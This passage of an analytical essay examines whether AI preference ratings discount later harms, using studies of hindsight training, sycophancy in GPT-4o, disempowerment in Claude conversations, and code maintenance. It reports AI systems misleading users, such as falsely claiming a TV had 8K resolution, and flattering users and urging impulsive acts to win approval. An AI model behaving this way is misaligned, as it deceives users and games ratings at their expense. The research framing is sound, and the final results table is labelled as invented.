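where r is the benefit or harm in period t, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, and γ is an exponential discount factor like δ. When the conversation ends, nobody has seen U. A rater can only estimate it by averaging over the situations she thinks she might be in, which gives what Liang and colleagues call the foresight value. Since her beliefs come partly from the chatbot, it can earn a high rating either by giving good advice or by making her too optimistic. Training rewards both. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

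The hindsight value replaces the rater's beliefs with outcomes from a simulator. The simulator may be wrong, but if it does not take its facts from the conversation, the chatbot cannot influence its errors. Suppose a coding system delivers A with a note that the design needs no maintenance. A user who believes the note values A at 10 hours. If the simulator shows her the repair in week eight, she values A at 4 hours, regardless of the note.

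A simulation has to stop somewhere. If raters see N periods of outcomes, Liang and colleagues prove that the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two outputs by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results in one period. Each extra period multiplies this limit by γ. With a weekly γ of 0.98, eight weeks of hindsight reduce it by only 15%, and a full year reduces it by 65%. That is the worst case, and the timing of the harm matters more in practice. A simulation of delivery A that reaches week eight shows the whole repair, and one that stops in week seven shows none of it. The proof also assumes that raters discount exponentially, so it does not cover raters with present bias.

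To train chatbots this way, the researchers used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to simulate raters. It played a customer choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course from three options. The customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about the features. The customer talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had served it better. In the conventional version it judged the shops immediately after the conversations. In the hindsight version it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement.

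Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each setting and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They scored the simulated customers' decisions by "true utility". A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In the shopping setting, Llama-2-7B conventionally trained with a reward model received an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. With hindsight training, its average rating was lower, at 0.41, but its average true utility was higher, at 0.18. In one conversation, a conventionally trained chatbot told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its information did not specify the resolution. The hindsight-trained version recommended a $1,438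 television that did have 8K resolution.

Hindsight corrects a rating only for the consequences the rater learns about. In another conversation, a hindsight-trained chatbot described a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks and did not mention a suitable one for $770. The simulated customer learned only about the dishwasher it had bought, so its rating could not reflect the extra $180. A simulation of A's future could have the same weakness if it included bugs but left out the time a new colleague would need to understand the code.

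The researchers also checked whether the simulated raters behaved like people. They asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. With only ten scenarios, though, a model that agreed with the majority 90% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of matching it in all ten.

### The experiment with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned half to each version of Llama-3-8B. Each person had a requirement for the product and questioned the chatbot by choosing from a short list of actions, such as asking about the price. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this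 choice to measure regret.

| How the chatbot was trained | Rating at delivery | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ratings at delivery | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| On hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally. The difference of 0.05 points is well within what chance could produce, so a developer comparing the chatbots on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice.

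The conventionally trained chatbot's average rating then fell by more than a point. The other chatbot's average barely moved, so people do not simply give lower ratings when asked a second time. Some of the other chatbot's users were disappointed too, but its users' expectations were about right on average.

Participants saw the outcome within minutes, and half of them finished the whole session in less than five. They received the same $1.10 whatever they bought. Nothing they were rating lay weeks ahead, so a person with a β of 0.83 had the same reason to change her rating as a person with a β of 1. The fall in ratings therefore shows that raters lacked knowledge, but it isn't evidence about β. It also isn't evidence about whether raters neglect losses to other people, because participants judged the purchase as if it were their own.

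This supports the view that raters fail to foresee later problems, but for a different reason than in Gabaix and Laibson's model, where distant events are hard to imagine. The missing feature was easy to imagine, and the chatbot had probably misled many of the buyers about it. Experience with maintenance may help an engineer picture a repair in week eight, but it won't protect her from a false statement she doesn't check.

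The results also suggest that the accuracy of ratings depends on the system people are rating. Ratings at delivery were significantly correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the conventional one, although the raters came from the same pool and did the same task. A developer who finds that ratings track outcomes for one model therefore cannot assume they will for the next, especially if it was trained on those ratings.

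### Teachers whose students do well later

Students usually rate a course when it ends, months or years before they use what they learned in more advanced courses. The students who give the ratings also experience the later outcome.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The Academy assigned students to professors at random, so good students could not choose popular teachers. Everyone in a course took the same exam, and in mathematics each professor marked one question for all the students, so lenient marking could not give one professor's class an advantage. Students had to take the follow-on courses even if they had done badly. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how each calculus professor affected results in calculus and in the follow-on courses.

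Professors tended to get better evaluations when their students did well in calculus itself (a correlation of 0.36 between the two rankings) but worse evaluations when their students did well in later courses (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for students' results in later courses had the sixth-best evaluations.

This could happen even if students did not dislike good preparation. The professors' rankings for current and later results had a correlation of −0.68, perhaps because some of them taught mainly for the exam. If students responded only to current results, the correlation between evaluations and later results would be about 0.36 × −0.68, or −0.24, which is close to the actual figure. Raters who ignore the future can therefore favour what harms them later, if what pleases them now tends to cause that harm. Delivery A saves more time now but takes up more later, so raters could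 prefer it for the same reason.

The pattern is weaker outside calculus. In an earlier version of their paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West described evaluations as poor predictors of results in follow-on courses.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) found a similar conflict at Bocconi University in Milan, which had randomly assigned its 1998 entrants to classes. The more effective teachers received worse evaluations, even though having the best teacher instead of the worst raised later exam grades by about 23% of a standard deviation and starting pay by about 1.4%.

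Their explanation is that good teachers make students work harder. In their model, students rate a course by how pleasant or unpleasant it has been so far, including the effort. Weaker students find the effort more unpleasant, so they may prefer a teacher who demands less. Consistent with this, evaluations matched teachers' effectiveness better in classes with more high-ability students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. One day's weather could not change the value of a whole course, so the ratings seem to partly reflect how students felt when they filled in the form.

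This resembles present bias, since the effort comes now and most of the benefit comes later. But a student who rates a course by how it felt may not be comparing present and future. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, Boring, Ottoboni and Stark interpret the same two experiments differently, arguing that students confuse the grade they expect with the long-term value of the course, which is a failure of knowledge.

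Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed this research and found the same difference between how ratings relate to learning at the end of a course and how they relate to performance in later courses. They suggest that useful difficulty lowers ratings while improving learning. This could happen because a student knows that hard exercises will help her but still resents them, or because she takes her struggles as a sign that she is learning little.

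These studies come closer than the chatbot experiment to the situation of a user who will maintain her own code. The student who rates the teacher also takes the later course, so the consequences don't fall on somebody else. The studies cannot separate impatience from ignorance, because nobody told students how well each teacher's former students had done. If people discount future gains more than future losses, as many experiments with money suggest, students may also neglect later learning, which is a gain, more than software users neglect later repairs, which are a loss.

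### Accepted suggestions in early Copilot

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first attempts to compare approval of AI-written code with what later happened to it, but it followed the code for only ten minutes. In early 2022, GitHub's Copilot suggested short pieces of code as developers typed, and they could accept or ignore each one. The study compared usage records with survey answers from 2,047 users.

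On average, 46% of the suggestions that users accepted were still completely unchanged after ten minutes, and 76% were mostly unchanged. Users who accepted a larger share of suggestions felt more productive, although the correlation was only 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes did not correlate with how productive users felt.

Users probably did not overlook the work of fixing what they accepted, because they had done it themselves. Ziegler and colleagues propose that an imperfect suggestion can still be a useful template. If so, editing it is part of the benefit, and a developer who changes half the lines may not regret accepting it.

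The same person accepted and edited the code, so the study largely avoids the problem of someone else having to fix what the rater accepted. It cannot show much about present bias, because ten minutes is too short for maintenance problems to appear. Ziegler and colleagues also warned against using the acceptance rate as the only measure of quality. A tool's developer could raise the rate by splitting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other, without helping anyone.

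### Whether AI-assisted code costs more later

A rater who ignores maintenance makes a mistake only if AI-written code needs extra maintenance. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Echoes of AI*. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 other developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. About 95% of all participants were professionals.

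AI assistants reduced the median time in the first phase by 30.7%. Developers in the second phase took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The quality of the final code was about the same in both groups.

Borg and colleagues found no sign of a large later slowdown, but they could have missed a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and 38 minutes is about 22% of the median time for ordinary code. They wanted 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 17% chance of detecting a small effect and a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of how long they had worked.

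Some details of the code suggest that AI assistance may have a downside. Developers who extended AI-assisted programs made an already complex piece of code worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the other programs, but they also simplified complex code more often.

The trial cannot show how much weight anyone gives to later work, because nobody chose between two programs at delivery. The researchers deliberately had a different developer do the later work, which is a good test of the code but means the first developer had no later difficulties to regret. They collected all the programs within about three months, so the trial also missed problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when a library changes or the original developer leaves.

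The developers worked in late 2024, mostly with tools that completed code or answered questions. AI agents now often write whole changes on their own. Borg and colleagues also cite research by He and colleagues on 806 software projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and automatic checks produced more warnings. That suggests more repair work later, although warnings don't directly measure repair time.

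### Merged changes and later fixes

Open-source projects record approvals as part of their normal work. A person or an AI agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and a project maintainer merges or rejects it. Researchers can then see how often people had to fix or remove the merged code.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. None of the five AI agents studied produced code that needed measurably more maintenance per line than human code in the same projects. Developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by the agent Devin about 1.3 times as often. If these figures are typical, maintainers who ignored the work needed after a merge would have made little error in comparing most agents with people.

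*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a study in which developers replaced agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates but corrected the agents' code about 1.5 times as often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a survival analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers changed agent code less often than human code, but that a larger share of the changes to agent code were corrections.

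These findings partly reflect different definitions of maintenance. Some researchers count every later change to a file, and others count only changes to the original lines or confirmed fixes. The findings also depend on how long researchers follow the code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) mentions a study that followed code for three weeks, which is too short to include the repair to delivery A. Code may also go unchanged because nobody uses it, so a low rate of change does not always mean the code was good.

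All these studies cover only changes that maintainers had approved, so they can measure how large the later problems were, but not whether maintainers who liked a change more were more likely to regret it. Comparing merged changes with rejected ones would not solve this, because rejected code never enters the project and needs no maintenance there. Rejection is also a poor substitute for a low rating. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent changes reflected clear failures by the agent.

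*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) comes closer to connecting approval with later work by examining whether lenient review at one company let through more defective AI-written code. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project within seven days of making an AI-labelled change than after other changes, from a base of 45.5%. The additional fixes appear to address defects that reviewers had missed.

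But those authors also submitted new features 4.8 points more often. Defects should not lead people to write more features, so the researchers used features to measure how busy the authors were. After they adjusted for this, the difference in bug fixes was only 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 points after fourteen, and neither was statistically significant. They also could not tell whether a fix changed the same files as the earlier change, so some of the fixes they counted may have been unrelated to it.

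Even a clear increase in fixes could have had several explanations. Reviewers might have overlooked the defects, or noticed them but cared more about releasing the code that week. The study counted only fixes by the person who submitted the original change, so reviewers might also have expected that person to do the repairs. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what reviewers expected when they approved the code. No study appears to have recorded those expectations and then measured the hours of maintenance that followed.

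## Whether preference data and trained models inherit the discount

A developer can train a system on ratings given at delivery without knowing what the raters expected. The reward model only has to predict the raters' choices, so it also learns whatever weight they gave to later problems. This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, but it is harder to tell how much it has happened in commercial systems. The evidence from AI raters comes mainly from ordinary users' thumbs ratings of ChatGPT and Claude. Other researchers have asked the language models themselves about delayed money.

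### How a reward model learns the raters' weight

Suppose an output brings an immediate benefit b and a later cost c, both in hours, and raters value it at b − wc. If one hour is worth one point of score, they prefer output 1 to output 2 with probability

P = σ((b₁ − wc₁) − (b₂ − wc₂)).

With enough data, the best scores r are those that reproduce the raters' actual choice probabilities. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in score, so r₁ − r₂ has to equal (b₁ − wc₁) − (b₂ − wc₂) for every pair. Therefore

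r = b − wc + a constant.

Each extra hour lost later lowers the score by w points, just as it lowered the raters' own valuation. More ratings make the estimate of w more precise without moving it towards 1. If a present hour is worth some number of points other than one, that number multiplies both b and wc, so a later hour still counts w times as much as a present one.

The derivation assumes that the reward model can detect which outputs will cause trouble later. It may do this better than the raters, since a model trained on millions of programs could link a shortcut to later bug reports. But reward training optimises it only to predict what raters chose. If the raters did not notice or mind the shortcut, the scores that best fit their choices include no penalty for it.

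*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the same argument about biases in general. Standard training treats all feedback as equally reliable, so a system can inherit "systematic irrationality from human judgment". The paper also describes annotators' reasoning as often myopic, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure how much weight annotators give to later drawbacks.

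### What optimisation does with a small discount

Delivery A saves 10 hours now but loses 6 to repair in week eight, while delivery B saves 6 hours now. Raters prefer A only if they discount the repair by more than a third. If they give the repair a weight of 0.75, B still scores higher, so the discount does no harm when these are the only two options. But a language model in training can produce far more than two kinds of output, and with so many, even a slight discount can change which one scores highest.

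Suppose a coding system can take more or fewer shortcuts. An output that adds c hours of work later saves 4√c hours now, so the first shortcuts save a lot of time and further ones save less and less. The output's true value is 4√c − c hours. More shortcuts are worth taking as long as they save more time now than they add later. The time saved grows at a rate of 2/√c hours per hour of later work, which falls to 1 at c = 4. At that point, the output saves 8 hours now and its true value is 4 hours.

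Training on a reward model with weight w maximises 4√c − wc instead. The system goes on adding shortcuts until 2/√c = w, which happens at c = 4/w². The true value of what it delivers is then

8/w − 4/w² = 4 − 4(1/w − 1)².

The table applies this to several weights. The weight of 0.938 is Cheung and colleagues' pooled β for money, 0.75 is their pooled β for other rewards, and 0.58 is the weight on a downside eight weeks away at the discount rate Kirby and co-authors measured in ordinary adults.

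| Weight w | Later cost chosen | Immediate benefit | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.938 | 4.55 | 8.53 | 4.26 | 3.98 |
| 0.75 | 7.11 | 10.67 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| 0.58 | 11.89 | 13.79 | 6.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 20 | 10 | −5 |

The loss depends on the square of (1/w − 1), so it starts small and grows quickly as w falls below 1. A weight of 0.938 wastes less than half a percent of the possible value, and a weight of 0.75 wastes 11%. At 0.5 the later drawbacks cancel the whole benefit, and below that users would be better off without the output. If present bias of the size economists usually measure were the only problem, training would do little damage in this example. But poor foresight or indifference to other people's work can push w much lower.

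The reward model's score rises as the true value falls. A developer who tracked only that score would think training was going well, and so would a developer who asked the same raters to judge the new outputs as soon as they received them.

The size of the loss depends on how many tempting shortcuts exist. If shortcuts beyond c = 4 saved no further time, a system trained at any weight above zero would stop there, and the discount would cause no loss. The penalty that keeps a system close to its starting point can also reduce the loss. If it prevented the system from going beyond c = 9, for example, a system trained at a weight of 0.5 would produce an output worth 3 hours instead of one worth nothing.

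### Why the ratings do not reveal the cause

If half the raters miss the repair to delivery A and the other half count it in full, A wins 55% of comparisons, the same as if everyone gave the repair a weight of 0.63. This weight is higher than the actual average of 0.5 because raters who miss the repair choose A almost every time, so their large error can't raise A's win rate much further.

Comparisons involving more later work could reveal such a mixed group. If raters compared B with a delivery that saves 16 hours now but adds 12 later, the mixed group would choose that delivery 56% of the time, while a group in which everyone had a weight of 0.63 would choose it 92% of the time. This test requires knowing how much later work each delivery causes, which ordinary preference data do not include.

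Even with perfect records of later work, researchers could not always tell why a rater discounted it. If all the later work in the data comes after about the same delay, a reward model would learn the same scores from a present-biased user with a β of 0.63, a patient user who thinks each piece of later work has a 63% chance of being needed, and an annotator who gives work that falls on other people 63% of its full weight.

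The cause of the discount makes no difference to the trained system. It does matter to a developer who wants better ratings, because telling raters that the repair is certain would correct only the mistaken forecast. Someone who corrects biased ratings statistically may not need to know the cause if they can measure the discount.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and started to reverse it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

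OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

In the shortcut example, suppose the primary signal includes later costs in full and users' ratings include half of them. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, later costs get a combined weight of 0.9 and the system delivers an output worth 3.95 hours. With equal shares, the weight is 0.75 and the output is worth 3.56 hours. If users' ratings make up four fifths, the weight falls to 0.6 and the value to 2.2 hours. User ratings that are harmless as a small part of the reward can therefore become damaging as their share grows. OpenAI has not published the proportions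 it used.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of rating. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers, and use of the product. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

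In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its fuller account of 2 May lists several changes, including tests for sycophancy, an opt-in trial phase, and a commitment to hold back a model because of its behaviour even when user trials look good. The changes do not include asking users for a second rating later. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction, so outsiders cannot judge from them whether it kept the promise.

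This is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that raters discount later harms. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal. Some users may enjoy agreement and would rate it just as highly a month later. Others may have given high ratings because they believed what the model told them, not because they were impatient.

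The problem also appeared quickly. By the Sunday after the release, two days of monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The same monitoring would have missed code that doesn't need repair until week eight.

### Thumbs ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined a much larger set of user ratings. They used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead a user to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really her own, or act against her values.

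Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. The pattern held across subjects, so it wasn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But users rated whole conversations and had no alternative answer for comparison, so the ratings can't show that a user would have preferred the riskier of two replies to the same message.

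A few conversations showed signs that harm had already occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, but those who seemed to have acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the regret that users often expressed in these conversations. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, they found a group of about 50 in which people had sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

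These ratings are low partly because the researchers searched for expressions of regret to find the conversations, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings reflect users having seen the outcome before they rated. Waiting longer to ask for a rating may not always help. Most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, and might have given the same thumbs up if asked again a month later.

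Sharma and colleagues collected no delayed ratings and saw only single conversations, so if someone sent a message, regretted it the next week and never told Claude, their data would not show the regret. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people twice, prompting them again when their browsing or email suggested they might have acted on a chatbot's answer. When people revised their trust, they mostly lowered it, but only eight people took part and the change was barely significant (p = 0.045).

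The Claude data also concern disempowerment, which is a different kind of harm from maintenance work. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A conversation in which a user gives a thumbs up to code that needs repair in week eight would not normally be counted as having that potential.

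### A direct test of a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, favours disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that tended to draw such answers, such as one from a user who wants Claude to confirm a doubtful belief. For each prompt they generated 32 answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had another model label the disempowering ones. They then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the answer that the preference model scores highest out of N. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards.

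The share of disempowering answers should have risen with N if the preference model had learned to reward them, and fallen if it had learned to penalise them. For a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share hardly changed.

This flat result could mean that the preference model did not inherit the users' apparent taste for such answers, but a moderate discount could also produce it. A reward model with a weight of two thirds gives deliveries A and B the same score, although B is worth two hours more, so choosing the highest-scoring delivery would not change the share of A. To rule out a discount, the researchers would have needed to know how strongly a preference model that counted the later harm in full would penalise these answers.

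There are simpler explanations too. The labels were noisy, and the labelling model sometimes labelled the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The standard preference model may also have been trained on ratings quite unlike users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues conclude that training with that preference model may not be enough to reduce disempowerment, and they suggest using people's long-term outcomes in preference learning.

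### How language models answer questions about delayed money

Researchers have also asked language models the questions that economists and psychologists ask people. In recent experiments, the models usually look more patient than people do. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to two small Qwen models and to versions of Claude and Gemini. *EconEvals* (2025) had 16 models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a month to five years. The table converts the discount rates into the weight each rate would give a cost eight weeks away.

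| Who answered | Method | Discount rate | Weight at eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby's comparison group | 27-question survey | 0.013 per day | 0.58 |
| Claude, Gemini and two Qwen models | Same survey | 0.0016–0.0025 per day | 0.88–0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | Search for the switching point | 0.018 per day (median) | 0.50 |
| 16 models in *EconEvals* | Choices for a user | 3.8–11.4% per year | 0.98–0.99 |

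The rates in *EconEvals* look like ordinary interest rates, which suggests that the models treat the question as a finance exercise. An experiment in *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) also suggests this. It asked seven models how much they would want in one year, and in ten years, instead of $100 today. The median answers were $105, which is $100 with 5% interest, and $259, which is almost exactly $100 after ten years of compound interest at 10%.

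When Erdem and Ashok estimated β and δ from such answers, most models scored higher on both than nearly all of the 53 countries in an international survey. Their formula gives a δ of 0.90 and a β of about 1.05 for the two median answers. The β is probably above 1 because the models used a lower interest rate for one year than for ten. In the formula, that difference appears as extra weight on everything that is not immediate.

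Erdem and Ashok also suggest a direct link between models' answers and raters. Across all 14 questions, the models answered more like people in Tanzania than people in any other country, and the researchers note that AI companies have hired many annotators in East Africa. This is weak evidence that models inherit time preferences from raters, because the resemblance to Tanzania depended mainly on questions about risk, and the workers in the researchers' main example were Kenyans who labelled toxic text rather than choosing between answers.

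Earlier experiments found that language models were less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reported discount rates for GPT models well above those documented in people, and the rates changed with the language of the question. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted money more steeply than people do, over delays from one month to 50 years. These experiments used older models and different sums and delays from the recent ones, so the contrast in results does not show that training has made models more patient.

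A hyperbolic curve in a model's choices does not by itself show that the model inherited present bias from raters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and various sums one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one badly, and the hyperbolic fit improved in larger models. The researchers left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. The models could have learned this pattern from the human writing in their initial training. Enke and colleagues also found that people produce a similar curve when a calculation is hard and involves no waiting.

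### Answers that change with the question

A discount rate is useful for predicting behaviour only if it stays roughly the same when the question changes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked this by raising or lowering the later sum until a model changed its answer. With this method, the typical rate for Qwen3-4B was about seven times the rate from the ordinary survey. The larger Qwen3-8B changed its answer on only eight of the 27 questions, however much the sum changed. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

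*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar problem in a wider set of models. A consistent decision-maker should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows, but most of the models did not. The models in *EconEvals* were much more consistent, especially the newer ones. Adding a user's name to the question hardly affected their discount rates, though this is a smaller change than altering the task or asking for written reasoning.

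Instructions can also fail to work as intended. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and then offered them small sums over a few weeks. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think about the future.

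Changing a model's internal activity works more reliably. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared the activity of Qwen3-32B as it processed short-term and long-term answers, then steered the model by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference. Without steering, the model advised waiting only if the later sum was about 2.7 times the immediate one, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Steering towards the short term raised that figure to 8.3, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. A developer could therefore change how patient a model's advice sounds without collecting new ratings.

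### Stated patience and delivered work

A model trained on people's ratings may learn to give patient answers about money and still take shortcuts in code that need too much repair later, because different ratings shape the two behaviours. When a rater compares two answers to a question about saving, she can see both sums and both dates. She gains nothing if the user takes the money today, so she may well prefer the answer that recommends waiting. When the same rater compares two programs, she can see that both run, but not how much repair each will need later.

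In the shortcut example, suppose raters count only half of the later repair time when they judge code, but prefer sensible financial advice. The trained system would choose code that needs 16 hours of repair later. When asked about money, it might apply an annual interest rate of 5%, which takes less than 1% off a cost eight weeks away. Nothing in training would force the two discounts to match. The system could simply have learned to write the kind of program that raters liked, without predicting the repair and deciding to discount it.

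For the same reason, a model that discounts money steeply does not necessarily deliver short-sighted work. It may answer questions about money the way impatient people in its training data do, but write code the way careful engineers do or the way expert reviewers prefer.

Finding that a system's code creates too much later work would not show that the system inherited the discount from raters, who are only one possible source of the problem. Developers also reward models for code that passes automatic tests. If those tests check only whether a program works today, ease of maintenance does not affect the reward. Models also learn from existing code, which contains plenty of shortcuts.

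One result hints that the way a model represents time affects its work as well as its advice. Mráz and Shenk had Qwen3-32B plan trips of several days while they turned the same internal dial. The plans passed more common-sense checks after a moderate turn towards the long term and fewer after a turn towards the short term. A very strong turn towards the long term also made the plans worse. The checks measured whether an itinerary was plausible when the model delivered it, so they did not capture problems that a traveller would discover later. The dial may also have changed other things, such as how abstractly the model reasoned.

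To show inheritance directly, researchers would need to train copies of one model on different ratings and compare the problems their work later causes. Liang and colleagues' comparison of shopping chatbots comes closest, but it shows only that a trained system can inherit poor foresight, not that it inherits present bias. Nobody appears to have run the experiment for code, which would require raters who know about the repair and still discount it, and then a count of the hours of work that each copy's programs need in week eight.

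## Measuring and correcting the discount in rating data

Suppose raters choose delivery A (10 hours saved now, 6 lost to a repair in week eight) over delivery B (6 hours saved now) 73% of the time. They may be impatient, they may not have foreseen the repair, or they may expect somebody else to do it. An experimenter could separate these causes by varying the date of the repair, telling only some raters about it, and varying who has to do it.

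Nobody appears to have run this experiment with people who rate AI output. The evidence on remedies comes mostly from laboratory subjects choosing between sums of money, although two makers of coding tools have described how they use later signals from software developers.

### An experiment to separate the three views

Each rater has to do some tedious transcription for the experimenter, and an AI system has already done part of it. Output A covers 60 minutes of the work due that day but contains errors that take 36 minutes to correct by hand. Output B covers only 36 minutes and has no errors. These figures match the example of the two deliveries, with six minutes for each hour, and B is again better overall because A saves only 24 minutes after corrections. The rater inspects both outputs, picks one and does the remaining work. All raters practise correcting errors first, and they receive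 all their pay on one date after the last correction.

The correction is due immediately, in one week, in eight weeks or in six months, and either the rater or another participant has to make it. All raters know who must correct any errors and when, but only half are told that A contains errors that take 36 minutes to correct. The others have to find the errors themselves. In every condition, the rater keeps the time saved today.

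With time measured in units of six minutes, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = σ(θ(4 − 6w)), where w = f × D × a.

Here f is the share of the correction that the rater foresees, D is the share left after discounting for delay, and a is the share she counts when somebody else does the work. If she does it herself, a = 1. If she knows about the errors and believes the experimenter, f = 1. The number θ measures how reliably raters pick the option they value more. Rearranging gives

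w = (4 − ln(P/(1 − P))/θ)/6.

The experimenter has to estimate θ from pairs with no later cost, because careless raters would otherwise look like discounters. If raters choose an output that saves one extra unit 73% of the time, θ is 1.

The three views predict different patterns in w. The table uses a β of 0.75 for present bias, an α of 1/16 per week for poor foresight (as in Gabaix and Laibson's model), and an a of 0.7 for work that falls on someone else.

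| View | Condition | Now | One week | Eight weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer immediate benefits | Told or not | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Raters fail to foresee later costs | Not told | 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Raters fail to foresee later costs | Told | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Present bias hardly applies when rating for others | Told, someone else pays | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

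If raters discounted hyperbolically, w would keep falling after the first week, much as it does under poor foresight, but telling raters about the errors would not bring w back to 1.

### Reading a set of invented results

The next table contains invented results, with 400 choices in each cell and θ = 1. Each cell gives the share of raters who chose A, followed by w.

| Who corrects the errors | Told? | Now | One week | Eight weeks | Six months |
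|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater | Yes | 12% (1.00) | 25% (0.85) | 24% (0.86) | 27% (0.83) |
| The rater | No | 14% (0.97) | 38% (0.75) | 73% (0.50) | 87% (0.35) |
| Someone else | Yes | 45% (0.70) | 46% (0.69) | 44% (0.71) | 47% (0.69) |
| Someone else | No | 47% (0.69) | 56% (0.63) | 82% (0.41) | 91% (0.28) |

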